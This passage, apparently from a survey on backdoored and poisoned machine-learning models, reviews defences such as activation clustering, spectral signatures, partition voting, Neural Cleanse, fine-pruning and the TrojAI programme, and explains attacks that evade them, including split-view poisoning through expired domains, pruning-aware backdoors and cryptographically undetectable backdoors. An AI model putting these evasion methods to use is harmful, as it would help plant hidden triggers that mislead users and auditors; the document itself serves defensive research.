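| 600,000 | 5 | 270,000 | 3 days |
| 5.85 billion | 50 | 340 million | 11 years |

If an attacker adds poisoned images equal to a fifth of the original set, one in six images in the combined set is poisoned. Tang and colleagues added this much for each target of their BadNets. The face-recognition dataset had about 600,000 images, and the simplest attack on it used five poisoned images. The last row uses the size of LAION-5B, a public list of links to captioned web images.

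The inspector has to read 5.8% of the dataset if it contains 50 poisoned images and 45% if it contains five, whatever the dataset's size. If an attacker needs a roughly fixed number of examples, as the study with 250 documents suggests for text models, a larger dataset means proportionally more reading for the inspector but no extra work for the attacker.

A sample of 35,000 images would contain about three of the 50 poisoned ones, and removing those would leave about 47 in the dataset. But one example may reveal the trigger and the target label, and she can then search for the rest.

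An employer who is worried about one particular door can also do better than sampling at random. In the face-recognition attacks, the poisoned pictures were all labelled with one colleague's name, so she could check every picture labelled with the name of someone allowed through that door. This might take an hour, and it works only if she can guess the target.

### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate ones

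The arithmetic holds only if the inspector recognises poison when she sees it. She would notice a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but not a cartoon blended into a face at 2% strength. In clean-label poisoning every label is correct, so she can't find the poison by looking for wrong labels.

Even a wrong label is weak evidence of an attack, because ordinary datasets contain so many. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong in ten widely used test sets, including ImageNet's. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels, and people then reviewed them. One might have expected these sets to be carefully checked, since the field uses them to measure progress.

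If the face collection had the same error rate, an inspector who checked 35,000 images would find more than 1,100 wrong labels, about three of them poison. She would have to notice that those three share a pattern and a target. The errors Northcutt and colleagues found did little harm, since correcting them didn't change the ranking of models. A dataset's owner therefore has a reason to tolerate a few percent of wrong labels, and an attacker can hide poisoned images among them.

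### Sorting images by what the network has learned

An automatic filter can examine every image, so it doesn't depend on a random sample happening to include a poisoned one. Two filters published in 2018 start by training a network on the suspect data. A backdoored network labels both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a Post-it note as speed-limit signs, but it responds to different features in each image. That difference may show in its activations, the outputs of its internal neurons.

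*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) records the activations of the last layer before the output for every training image. (This is Bryant Chen, not the Xinyun Chen of the face-recognition attacks.) The method groups the images by label, compresses each image's activations to ten numbers and uses k-means, a standard algorithm, to split each group into two clusters.

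K-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test was to remove a cluster, train a new network without it and see how that network labels the removed images. Most legitimate images get their old label back, while most poisoned ones get the label of what they really show, as 90% to 98% of poisoned digits did. A quicker test measures how cleanly the two clusters separate, but it gave a class of warning signs the same score with and without poison.

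When a tenth of the handwritten digits were poisoned, the clustering correctly sorted 99.97% of images into poisoned and clean. The same procedure sorted only 58.6% correctly when applied to raw pixels, so the filter needs the network's activations. On American road signs with a Post-it trigger, clustering the activations produced no mistakes when 15% or 33% of a class was poisoned. But the researchers couldn't get the road-sign backdoor to work with 10% or less, so the perfect score doesn't show whether the method can find rarer poison.

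Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same kind of activations but score each image separately:

scoreᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

R(xᵢ) is the list of activations for image i, R̄ is the average of these lists over all images with the same label, and v is the direction in which the lists vary most. If a class contains a small group of poisoned images that the network processes differently, their activations add variation along the line between them and the clean images. The direction v then points roughly from the clean images to the poisoned ones, which get the highest scores. The defender deletes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

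The test used CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes. The researchers added 250 or 500 mislabelled images, each with a small mark, sometimes a single pixel. In their main results, the filter left between 0 and 57 of these in the training set. After retraining, the trigger worked at most one percentage point more often than on a network trained without poison.

### Poison that the filters miss

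Tran and colleagues also prove when their filter is bound to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and σ² a limit on how much the clean and the poisoned activations each vary in any direction. The filter separates the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least

6σ² / ε

To meet this condition, the averages must be 7.7σ apart when 10% of the images are poisoned, 24.5σ apart at 1%, and 77σ apart at 0.1%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the filter may succeed at smaller distances. Still, rare poison is harder for a filter to find, as well as for an inspector, since a small group adds little to the data's overall spread.

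The defender also has to guess an upper limit for the number of poisoned images, and the method then deletes one and a half times that number from every class. If she sets the limit at 500, it deletes 750 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, or 7,500 in all, even if only one class contains poison.

A more capable attacker can keep poisoned images from standing out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) uses poisoned images that have correct labels and don't show the trigger. Each test placed 100 of them among 800 images of the target class. The researchers told the filter which class to search and had it remove 135 images. For most pairs of classes, none of the 135 was poisoned, and in the best case the filter caught almost half of the poisoned images. The poisoned and clean activations overlapped, so the filter had no separate group to find. Bryant Chen and his co-authors had seen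 no obvious way for an attacker to cause this overlap without controlling training, though they asked for more work on the question.

Both filters did poorly in later tests by other researchers. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested them against eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of pictures with the trigger that the retrained network labelled correctly. Without a trigger, the undefended networks scored about 87%.

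| Labels on the poison | Poisoned share of the set | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Method of Khaddaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.5% | 19.9 | 19.7 | 31.0 | 85.1 |
| False | 5% | 12.9 | 12.9 | 13.6 | 83.1 |
| False | 1.5% | 49.6 | 48.9 | 78.2 | 84.1 |
| False | 5% | 10.7 | 10.8 | 13.3 | 83.7 |
| Correct | 1.5% | 75.6 | 82.8 | 85.4 | 83.7 |
| Correct | 5% | 41.9 | 51.1 | 85.6 | 84.8 |
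| Correct | 5% | 71.7 | 73.3 | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| Correct | 10% | 52.1 | 56.8 | 71.9 | 84.7 |

Activation clustering made almost no difference to the attacks with false labels, although it had caught such attacks nearly perfectly in its inventors' tests. Spectral signatures did well on several of the clean-label attacks but failed on three of the four with false labels. The amount of poison may partly explain these failures. Five percent of CIFAR-10 is 2,500 images, five times the most that Tran and colleagues had tried, although one attack with only 750 images also got through.

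### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Khaddaj and colleagues give a more fundamental reason why filters are unreliable. They pasted pictures of hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet and left every label correct. A network trained on these images tended to classify any picture as a cat when they added a hat to it. By the usual definition, this is a backdoor with the hat as its trigger.

A second dataset could match the first pixel for pixel without anyone having attacked it, if the cats' owners had really dressed them in hats. A filter that examines only the data must classify both datasets the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. It can do better only by relying on assumptions about what natural pictures look like or what attackers do.

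Standard image datasets can produce triggers that nobody planted. Adding a tennis ball to a picture makes an ordinary ImageNet classifier likely to label it "tennis ball", and other researchers have found that antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on natural triggers of this kind. The method rated many sets of clean images as more suspicious than sets that included images with the trigger.

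Every filter therefore relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. Activation clustering and spectral signatures depend on poisoned examples forming a separate group inside the network. Other defences depend on the trigger being small, which is not true when the trigger is a hat. Others rely on the assumption that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, which may not hold for a clean-label attack.

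Khaddaj and colleagues chose to assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more training example with the feature changes the network's answers on other examples that have it:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the network's average performance on examples with the feature when k training examples have it. They argue that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted one first. This is a sensible answer for someone who wants a network without easy triggers, whatever their origin, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether a supplier cheated.

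The method worked against all eight attacks and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by about two or three points. To estimate the strength of features, however, the researchers trained 100,000 small networks on random halves of the dataset for each attack. In one case, their assumption failed because half of the dataset already contained so many poisoned images that one more changed nothing, and the measured strength was close to zero. They fixed this by training on 30% of the data at a time, a size they chose after looking at how the network responded to the poison they had planted. A real defender couldn't make that check but could try several sizes.

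### Training on separate parts and voting

A defender can also leave the poison in and limit its effect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into k parts, trains a separate network on each and combines their predictions by a vote. It assigns each image to a part by adding up the image's pixel values, dividing the total by k and taking the remainder. The assignment depends only on the image itself, so an attacker who adds an image can't move other images from one part to another.

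Suppose 50 networks vote on a stop sign with a sticker, and 42 classify it as "stop", 6 as "speed limit" and 2 as something else. Each poisoned image ends up in only one part of the training data, so it can corrupt at most one network and change one vote. Seventeen poisoned images could shift the count to 25 for "stop" and 23 for "speed limit", and "stop" would still win. In general, the number of added or removed images that the vote can withstand is about half the gap between the top two labels. The guarantee holds for any trigger and any poison, including clean-label poison, even if no one finds the poison.

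This defense assumes that the sticker alone doesn't fool the networks, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out. That may not always hold, because in the BadNets experiments a yellow square also lowered the accuracy of a network trained on clean data.

The price is that each network learns from a small part of the data:

| Pictures | Parts | Accuracy of one network (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Added or removed images that half the test pictures withstand |
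|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| German road signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |

The German road-sign set has 39,209 training images. Splitting it 50 ways gives each network about 18 images per class, and the networks' combined vote misreads more than one sign in ten, about nine times as many as the average person. Splitting the set 100 ways ought to allow a stronger guarantee, since more networks can outvote more poison, but the networks become so inaccurate that the guarantee shrinks.

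Twenty images are also only 0.05% of the training set. Barni, Kallas and Tondi put stripes on about 200 road signs, and altering an existing image counts as two changes because it removes one image and adds another. An attack that exceeds the guaranteed number may still fail, but the defender has no proof that it will.

If the attacker can change only labels, every network can first learn from all the pictures without their labels. The networks' vote on road signs is then 95.8% accurate, and for half of the test pictures it withstands 176 false labels. These results don't apply to a BadNets attacker, who also changes the pictures.

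Researchers have improved on the method without removing the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets stronger guarantees by using each image in several networks, according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that splitting and voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, if its conjecture is true and the networks learn from as few examples as possible. More recent work on guarantees includes *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026), which covers altered labels, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), which covers backdoors.

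A classifier that starts from a pre-trained network can learn from fewer examples, but the guarantee covers only the data that the defender splits up. If somebody poisoned the pre-trained network's training data or tampered with the network itself, all 50 voters could inherit the same backdoor.

### Lists of links

Inspection, filtering and splitting all require access to the data. Many web-scale image datasets are just lists of web addresses with captions, because storing the images would be expensive and might breach copyright or privacy. Each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years after the maintainer first collected them.

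Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker can use the delay. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and then anybody can buy them. The new owner can serve a different picture at the old address. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards gets the attacker's picture instead of the harmless one the maintainer saw. The researchers call this split-view poisoning.

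Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the 408 million images listed in LAION-400M. By buying some of these domains for $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. The share is higher in older lists, such as the one behind VGG-Face, which had lost 3.7% of its images to expired domains. New lists are also vulnerable because collecting one can take a year, long enough for some domains to expire. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000.

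The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloads these lists. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they served no images.

Attackers can't edit the captions, so they have to buy domains whose images already have suitable ones. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. By replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, they made a network misclassify a chosen image in 60% of trials. This was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor, but it shows that an attacker can do damage by controlling only the images.

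Another attack targets collections built from regular snapshots. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but the site copies its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can make an edit shortly before the copy, and the snapshot keeps it permanently. A cautious estimate is that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, ignoring limits on how fast one person can edit. Copying the articles in random order over a day, or holding each snapshot back until editors have reviewed it, would stop most of these attacks.

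Checksums guard against replaced pictures. The maintainer computes a checksum for every image when collecting it, and the download program discards any image that no longer matches. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added checksums, and the researchers added a checking option to the most popular download program.

Strict checking can discard much of a dataset, though. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, a list from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files, so a user who insists on a match keeps only a third of the dataset. Most of the mismatches probably had innocent causes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Looser fingerprints tolerate resizing, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that matches the original's fingerprint.

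Checksums also work only if somebody checks them, as with the Caffe models. Two older face datasets had published checksums for years, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one verified them. Checksums don't help either if the attacker bought the domain before the maintainer collected the picture.

A developer has a fixed copy of the files she trained on, unless she deleted them, and can keep it for an auditor. An outsider who rebuilds the dataset from the published list gets a different version each time.

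### What audits of web data have found

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison training data. They searched Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original images, for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. They found one, which belonged to a speculator and returned advertisements.

The same search was harder in LAION-400M because of the dataset's size. By August 2022, 183 million of its images had changed noticeably, across 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains. The researchers looked at a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and saw nothing malicious. This makes a large attack through a few domains less likely, but the check would almost certainly have missed 50 poisoned images on a small site.

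Audits for offensive content in training data have found a great deal of it. Birhane and co-authors reported pornography, images of rape and racist slurs in LAION-400M. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset, which had been public since 2022, and later released a cleaned version.

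A thousand images among 5.85 billion is about one in six million, so a random inspection would have been very unlikely to find one. The Stanford researchers succeeded largely because child-protection organisations keep fingerprints of known abuse images, and a computer can check millions of pictures against such a list, however rare the matches are. The LAION case is good evidence that an auditor can find rare material she already has a record of, and that the makers of a web-scale dataset may not know what is in it. It is weak evidence that she could find a backdoor, because a new poisoned image would not be on any list.

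### When an audit has a good chance

Searching the training data for poison works best on small datasets that one team collected itself. One person could look through the whole German road-sign benchmark, and its makers know where every image came from. An outsider would have to get any added image past them. Looking through the images would expose most of the road-sign attacks described so far.

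Recording where each image came from helps even when the image itself shows no sign of poisoning. An employer who records who supplied each face photograph can limit how many one person may add under one name, or remove a suspect's photographs and retrain the model. For web data, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and caption only if they appear together on many different sites, so that an attacker would have to control many sites.

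*SAGE* (2026) cleans training data by comparing it with verified examples, so the filter doesn't rely wholly on the suspect data. The defender must still keep poison out of the verified set, even though feature-collision attacks aim to make poisoned images resemble legitimate ones. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts an older filter to models of program code, where the attacks it covers succeeded every time with only 1% of the data poisoned.

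In May 2025, the US agencies NSA and CISA and foreign partners also advised organisations, in non-binding guidance, to track where their training data comes from and to protect it with checksums and digital signatures. Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that release new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Companies must list the main web domains in the official template, but not individual files, so an outsider can learn roughly where a company got its data but can't use the summary to look for 50 poisoned images.

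## Searching the finished network for a trojan

A user who downloads a classifier usually has its weights and some clean images of her own, but not the data its developer trained it on. She doesn't know what the trigger looks like, or whether there is one. But she can run the network on any picture she likes, look inside it and retrain it.

### Rebuilding the trigger

To make a clean network classify every road sign as a speed limit, someone would have to change a large part of each picture. If the network has a backdoor, a patch the size of a sticker is enough. *Neural Cleanse* (Bolun Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) therefore searches, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the network assign that label to every picture, and checks whether one label needs a much smaller patch than the others.

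A patch consists of a pattern of colours, Δ, and a mask, m. At each pixel the mask has a value between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ

For a label t, the program adjusts m and Δ in small steps to minimise this quantity over the user's clean images:

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

The first term is small when the network f gives the patched pictures the label t. In the second, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so this term penalises large patches. The program changes λ during the search so that f still gives the label t to more than 99% of the patched images. It runs one search per class, so the 43 classes of German road signs produce 43 patch sizes.

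To decide whether one size is suspiciously small, the program finds the median size and each label's distance from it. The median of those distances is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. Each label then gets an anomaly index:

anomaly index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The program flags a label if its index is above 2 and its patch is smaller than the median.

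Suppose a classifier has seven labels, with patches of size 15, 50, 58, 64, 72, 80 and 95. The median is 64, and the distances from it are 49, 14, 6, 0, 8, 16 and 31. The median distance is 14, so the denominator is 1.4826 × 14, or 20.8. The label with the smallest patch has an index of 49/20.8 = 2.4, and the program flags it. The next smallest has an index of 0.7.

Wang and his co-authors say that a label with an index above 2 has a probability of more than 95% of being an outlier. The risk of a false alarm for the whole network can be much higher than 5%, because every label is tested. If the sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of labels not targeted by a trojan would fall this far below the median. That is about one label in a network with 43 labels, and 29 in a network with 1,283.

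### How well it works on road signs

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four BadNets and two face-recognition networks from the retraining attack of Liu, Ma and colleagues. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean networks were all below 2. But in the backdoored network for 1,283 faces, the program flagged 23 clean labels as well as the infected one, about as many false alarms as expected by chance.

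The trigger in the BadNet for German road signs was a white square of four by four pixels in one corner of the image. It worked on 97.4% of test images, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 96.5%, compared with 96.8% for a network without the trojan. The search found a patch in the same corner with a size of 14.7, compared with 16 for the real trigger.

The reconstructed patches matched the real triggers less closely on the two retrained networks. They were about 11 and 6 times smaller than the triggers and appeared in other parts of the picture, yet they set off the backdoor just as reliably. A user can therefore learn that a network has a backdoor without learning what the attacker's trigger looks like.

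The search took about 15 seconds per face, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283. The retrained networks are larger and have 2,622 labels, so a full analysis could take up to 17 days. To save time, the researchers stopped each search early, then finished it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and another 100 chosen at random. This cut the time for the 1,283 faces to 1.3 hours.

The reconstructed patch can also be used to repair the network. The user adds it to some clean pictures, keeps their correct labels and trains the network on them, so that it unlearns the trigger. After one pass over such a set, the road-sign trigger's success rate fell from 97.4% to 0.14%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. Training on clean pictures without the patch left the success rate at 95.7%. The researchers used a tenth of the original training set for these repairs, or about 3,500 pictures of road signs,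 which is more than many users would have.

### Backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses

The method assumes that the trigger is small, that it works on almost any picture and that most labels are clean. Wang and his co-authors tested the method against attacks that break these assumptions.

On German road signs, a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture, was no longer an outlier. The limit depends on how large a patch the clean labels need, and was 18% of the picture for handwritten digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces. A white square that large is hard to miss on a real sign, but a faint pattern could cover the whole picture and still be inconspicuous.

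The outlier test also failed when the attacker infected more than eight of the 43 road-sign labels, because that many small patches raise the MAD. In the example with seven labels, infecting three might give patch sizes of 14, 15, 16, 64, 72, 80 and 95. The median is still 64, but the MAD rises to 31, so the smallest patch has an index of only 1.1. The searches still worked in the researchers' tests, and a person could recognise small white squares in the reconstructed patches. The search failed on TrojanNet, probably because its module gives almost no gradient to follow.

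When nine triggers led to the same label, a single search found only one of them. Three rounds of searching and repairing brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

Some triggers work on only one class, such as a sticker that makes the network read stop signs as speed limits but doesn't affect other signs. These are harder to find because no small patch changes the label of every picture. The user has to search each pair of original and target labels separately, which means 1,806 searches for 43 labels. Wang and his co-authors did this successfully on handwritten digits, with one infected pair.

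Later attacks have avoided the detector in other ways. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) reports nearly the same anomaly index for clean and backdoored networks on German road signs. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), Neural Cleanse flagged none of the infected labels. People who invent an attack have little reason to tune a detector carefully, so these failures may be somewhat exaggerated. But they are consistent with the weaknesses that Wang and his co-authors found in their own detector.

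### Removing idle neurons

Fine-pruning tries to remove a trojan without finding its trigger. In the BadNets experiments, some neurons responded to the sticker but stayed inactive on ordinary signs. Liu and colleagues, from the same group at New York University, proposed removing such neurons. The user runs her clean images through the network and records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. She then deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when accuracy on clean images has fallen by a set amount.

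With a limit of four percentage points, this cut the success rate from 99% to 0% for a face-recognition backdoor and from 98% to 35% for a road-sign backdoor. The backdoors stopped working only after she had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. The networks could lose that many because they had far more neurons than their tasks required.

An attacker who expects pruning can prepare for it. He trains a clean network, removes the idle neurons himself and trains the remaining ones on poisoned data, so that the backdoor has to use the same neurons as ordinary recognition. He then puts the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they stay idle. When the user prunes the network, she removes these idle neurons first. In the face network, accuracy on clean images fell below 23% before the backdoor began to fail.

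Fine-tuning on clean images has the opposite weakness. It changes only neurons that clean images activate, so it leaves a separate set of backdoor neurons alone but can disrupt shared ones. Fine-pruning combines the two: the user prunes first and then fine-tunes. These are the attack success rates in percent:

| Network | Attacker | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Ordinary | 100 | 0 | 0 |
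| Faces | Expects pruning | 99.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Spoken digits | Ordinary | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Spoken digits | Expects pruning | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0 |
| American road signs | Ordinary | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| American road signs | Expects pruning | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 points and rose on road signs. The whole procedure took minutes on powerful graphics processors.

The road-sign backdoor makes the network give signs random wrong labels, so its success rate here is the share of accuracy lost when the sticker is added. In the original BadNets experiments, the sticker lowered the accuracy of a network with no backdoor from 90% to 82%, a success rate of 9%. Part of the remaining 28.8% success rate therefore comes from the sticker itself, but probably about two-thirds comes from the backdoor.

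Liu and his co-authors don't claim that fine-pruning is guaranteed to remove a backdoor, because an attacker might find weights from which fine-tuning never removes it. Wang and his co-authors had less success with fine-pruning, which quickly reduced their German road sign network's accuracy on ordinary images.

### Inspecting the weights without any pictures

Some detectors need no images but learn from a collection of other networks, some clean and some backdoored. For each layer, the program computes simple statistics of the weights, such as the largest weight, the average and the overall size, or breaks the layer's table of weights into its main directions and measures their strength. An ordinary classifier then learns to tell clean networks from backdoored ones using these numbers.

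The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do exactly the same thing with their neurons in different orders. Comparing the first weight of one with the first weight of the other therefore means little. One solution is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them.

This takes very little computing time, but somebody first has to build the collection, and it must resemble the suspect network. The largest test of such methods, and of trigger reconstruction, was a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community.

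### The TrojAI programme

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022. Its premise was that a user receives a finished model and can't see how the supplier trained it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST, the US standards agency, tested the trojan detectors.

For each round, NIST trained a set of models, about half of them with trojans. It published some for the research teams to learn from and kept the rest hidden. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package, which NIST ran on machines without an internet connection. The detector had to estimate the probability that each hidden model contained a trojan. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 published image classifiers and 200 hidden ones. Over the whole programme, the testers made 19,264 models.

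The early image classifiers recognised artificial traffic signs pasted onto street scenes, with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Later triggers worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. Some were colour filters over the whole picture, which a search for a small patch would miss. The organisers also gave the teams fewer practice models over time, in some rounds only one clean and one trojaned, because a real user wouldn't have a thousand labelled models. Other rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models.

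TrojAI came to rank detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the round on models that recognise malicious PDF files, a Boston University detector that measured which parts of an input most influenced the model's answer reached up to 0.99. The method doesn't suit every task. In object detection, for example, its developers say triggers usually leave no clear sign in these measurements.

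A detector that scores well on a test set that is half trojaned can still raise many false alarms in practice. For example, a detector might catch 95% of trojaned models and wrongly flag 2% of clean ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 98% of its alarms would be correct. In a public collection of 100,000 models, of which 100 have trojans, it would catch 95 trojaned models but also flag about 2,000 clean ones.

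False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A badly trained classifier makes consistent mistakes that look like a backdoor, and a clean one can have weaknesses that an adversarial patch exploits. The testers tried to make their clean models accurate and hard to fool so that poor quality wouldn't set off the detectors. Even so, the teams had to add filters to remove false alarms. Reese and colleagues also found what they call "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that nobody had planted, similar to the tennis-ball trigger in ImageNet classifiers.

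The final report concludes that trigger reconstruction was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, although it is slow. Inspecting weights is fast and works best on small models with a good reference collection. On large models, the signs of a trojan are hard to find among the other weights. Methods developed for images often failed on text until the teams substantially reworked them.

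### Repairs in TrojAI

Near the end of the programme, IARPA added rounds in which teams had to repair models. It scored the results by what it called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of the attack success rate removed) × (share of clean accuracy kept)

If a repair cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 20% and lowers accuracy from 95% to 90%, its fidelity is 0.80 × 0.947, or 0.76. For clean models, the first factor is always 1.

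On image classifiers, the research company SRI reached 0.97. Its method compares the network's internal activity with its activity on 300 clean reference pictures and corrects anything suspicious as the network runs. The triggers still worked 7% of the time. SRI had trained the method on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them with trojans, and this training probably helped it with similar attacks. In a related test that used a different kind of reference picture, the triggers worked 29% of the time.

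Language models were much harder to repair. The best entry on the published leaderboard had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers in the repaired models still worked 66% of the time on average. A team that did nothing would have scored about 0.43, because leaving a clean model alone earns a full score and the leaderboard's averages imply that about 43% of the models were clean.

Reese and his co-authors conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a trojan completely without damaging the model, or how to be certain that it is gone. They describe large language models as a "security crisis" because they accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation. They recommend combining model tests with checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs, and monitoring after release.

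### Scanning language models

A language model can output its own trigger, which an image classifier can't do because it only returns labels. In one TrojAI round, the testers used "mercury laboratory thermometer" as a trigger phrase. The phrase appeared so often in the fine-tuning data that the model completed it whenever a prompt ended with "mercury", so the testers had to find less obvious ways to insert trojans.

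*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) uses the model's output in a similar way and needs no access to the weights. The program gives the model a prompt, feeds the answer back as the next prompt and repeats this many times. In tests on six fine-tuned open-weight models, it found a trigger in 2.16% of these steps, compared with 0.83% when it repeated the same prompt. On clean models, feeding the output back raised two false alarms in 1,185 steps, and repeating the prompt raised none in 1,200.

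The false-alarm rate of 0.17% is per step. If one alarm were enough to flag a model, a 200-step scan would wrongly flag a clean model about 29% of the time. The same scan would find about four triggers in an average backdoored model, so requiring two alarms would help. But results varied widely between models. The rate of finding triggers was 7% on Qwen-3, and neither method found anything in one of the six models, so a scan without alarms is weak evidence that a model is clean.

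A user with the weights of both a fine-tuned model and the original can examine what the fine-tuning changed. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a test of this kind that at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual speed, but the researchers had set the test's threshold using models trained at the usual speed. After they rescaled the changes in each model to a common size, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still caught every backdoored model in that run.

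Zero false alarms in six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%, so the result is promising but preliminary. The backdoored models also scored closer to the threshold outside SmolLM2, the model family the researchers had used to develop the test. Scores were 2.2 to 12.3 times the threshold on SmolLM2 and 1.3 to 4.5 times on Qwen, where the threshold depended on a single clean model. The first error may also matter for other scanners, because a user rarely knows what settings a stranger used for fine-tuning.

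### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Better scanners can't find every trojan. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find.

Their first result concerns a user who can only send inputs to the model and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, in which the holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. The attacker modifies an ordinary classifier so that it returns the answer he wants whenever tiny details of the input contain a valid signature for the rest of it. He holds the secret key, so he can sign any picture. A user without the key could test the classifier for years without finding an input on which it differs from the original, because finding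 one would mean forging a signature.

This method works with any classifier and requires only that secure digital signatures exist. But the proof doesn't cover a user who can look inside the model, and she might find the part that checks signatures. The trigger also has to be exact to the last bit, so a sticker photographed by a car's camera wouldn't work.

The second result holds even when the user has full access to the architecture, weights and training data. It applies to a narrower group of models, which pass each input through a layer of randomly chosen features and train only what comes after it. The attacker uses the agreed training method and clean data, and tampers only with the random numbers. These numbers look random to everyone else but contain a pattern that lets the attacker change the model's answer. For one such method, random Fourier features, the proof assumes that a problem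 called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. Cryptographers believe it is as hard as some problems used in modern encryption.

An auditor could check every training image for this model and find nothing, because nobody poisoned any of them. To get a safe model, she would have to rerun the training with her own random numbers.

Goldwasser and her co-authors conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under these assumptions. This is right as a general claim about all possible attackers, since no scanner is guaranteed to catch every backdoor. Scanners can still catch some of the attacks people have built so far. Neural Cleanse found BadNets backdoors, and the second proof doesn't cover networks in which every layer is trained, such as the road-sign networks.

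### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who can make a backdoor harmless may not need to know whether it exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that this is sometimes possible even for undetectable backdoors. Their method needs no access to the weights. It relies on the pattern in the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

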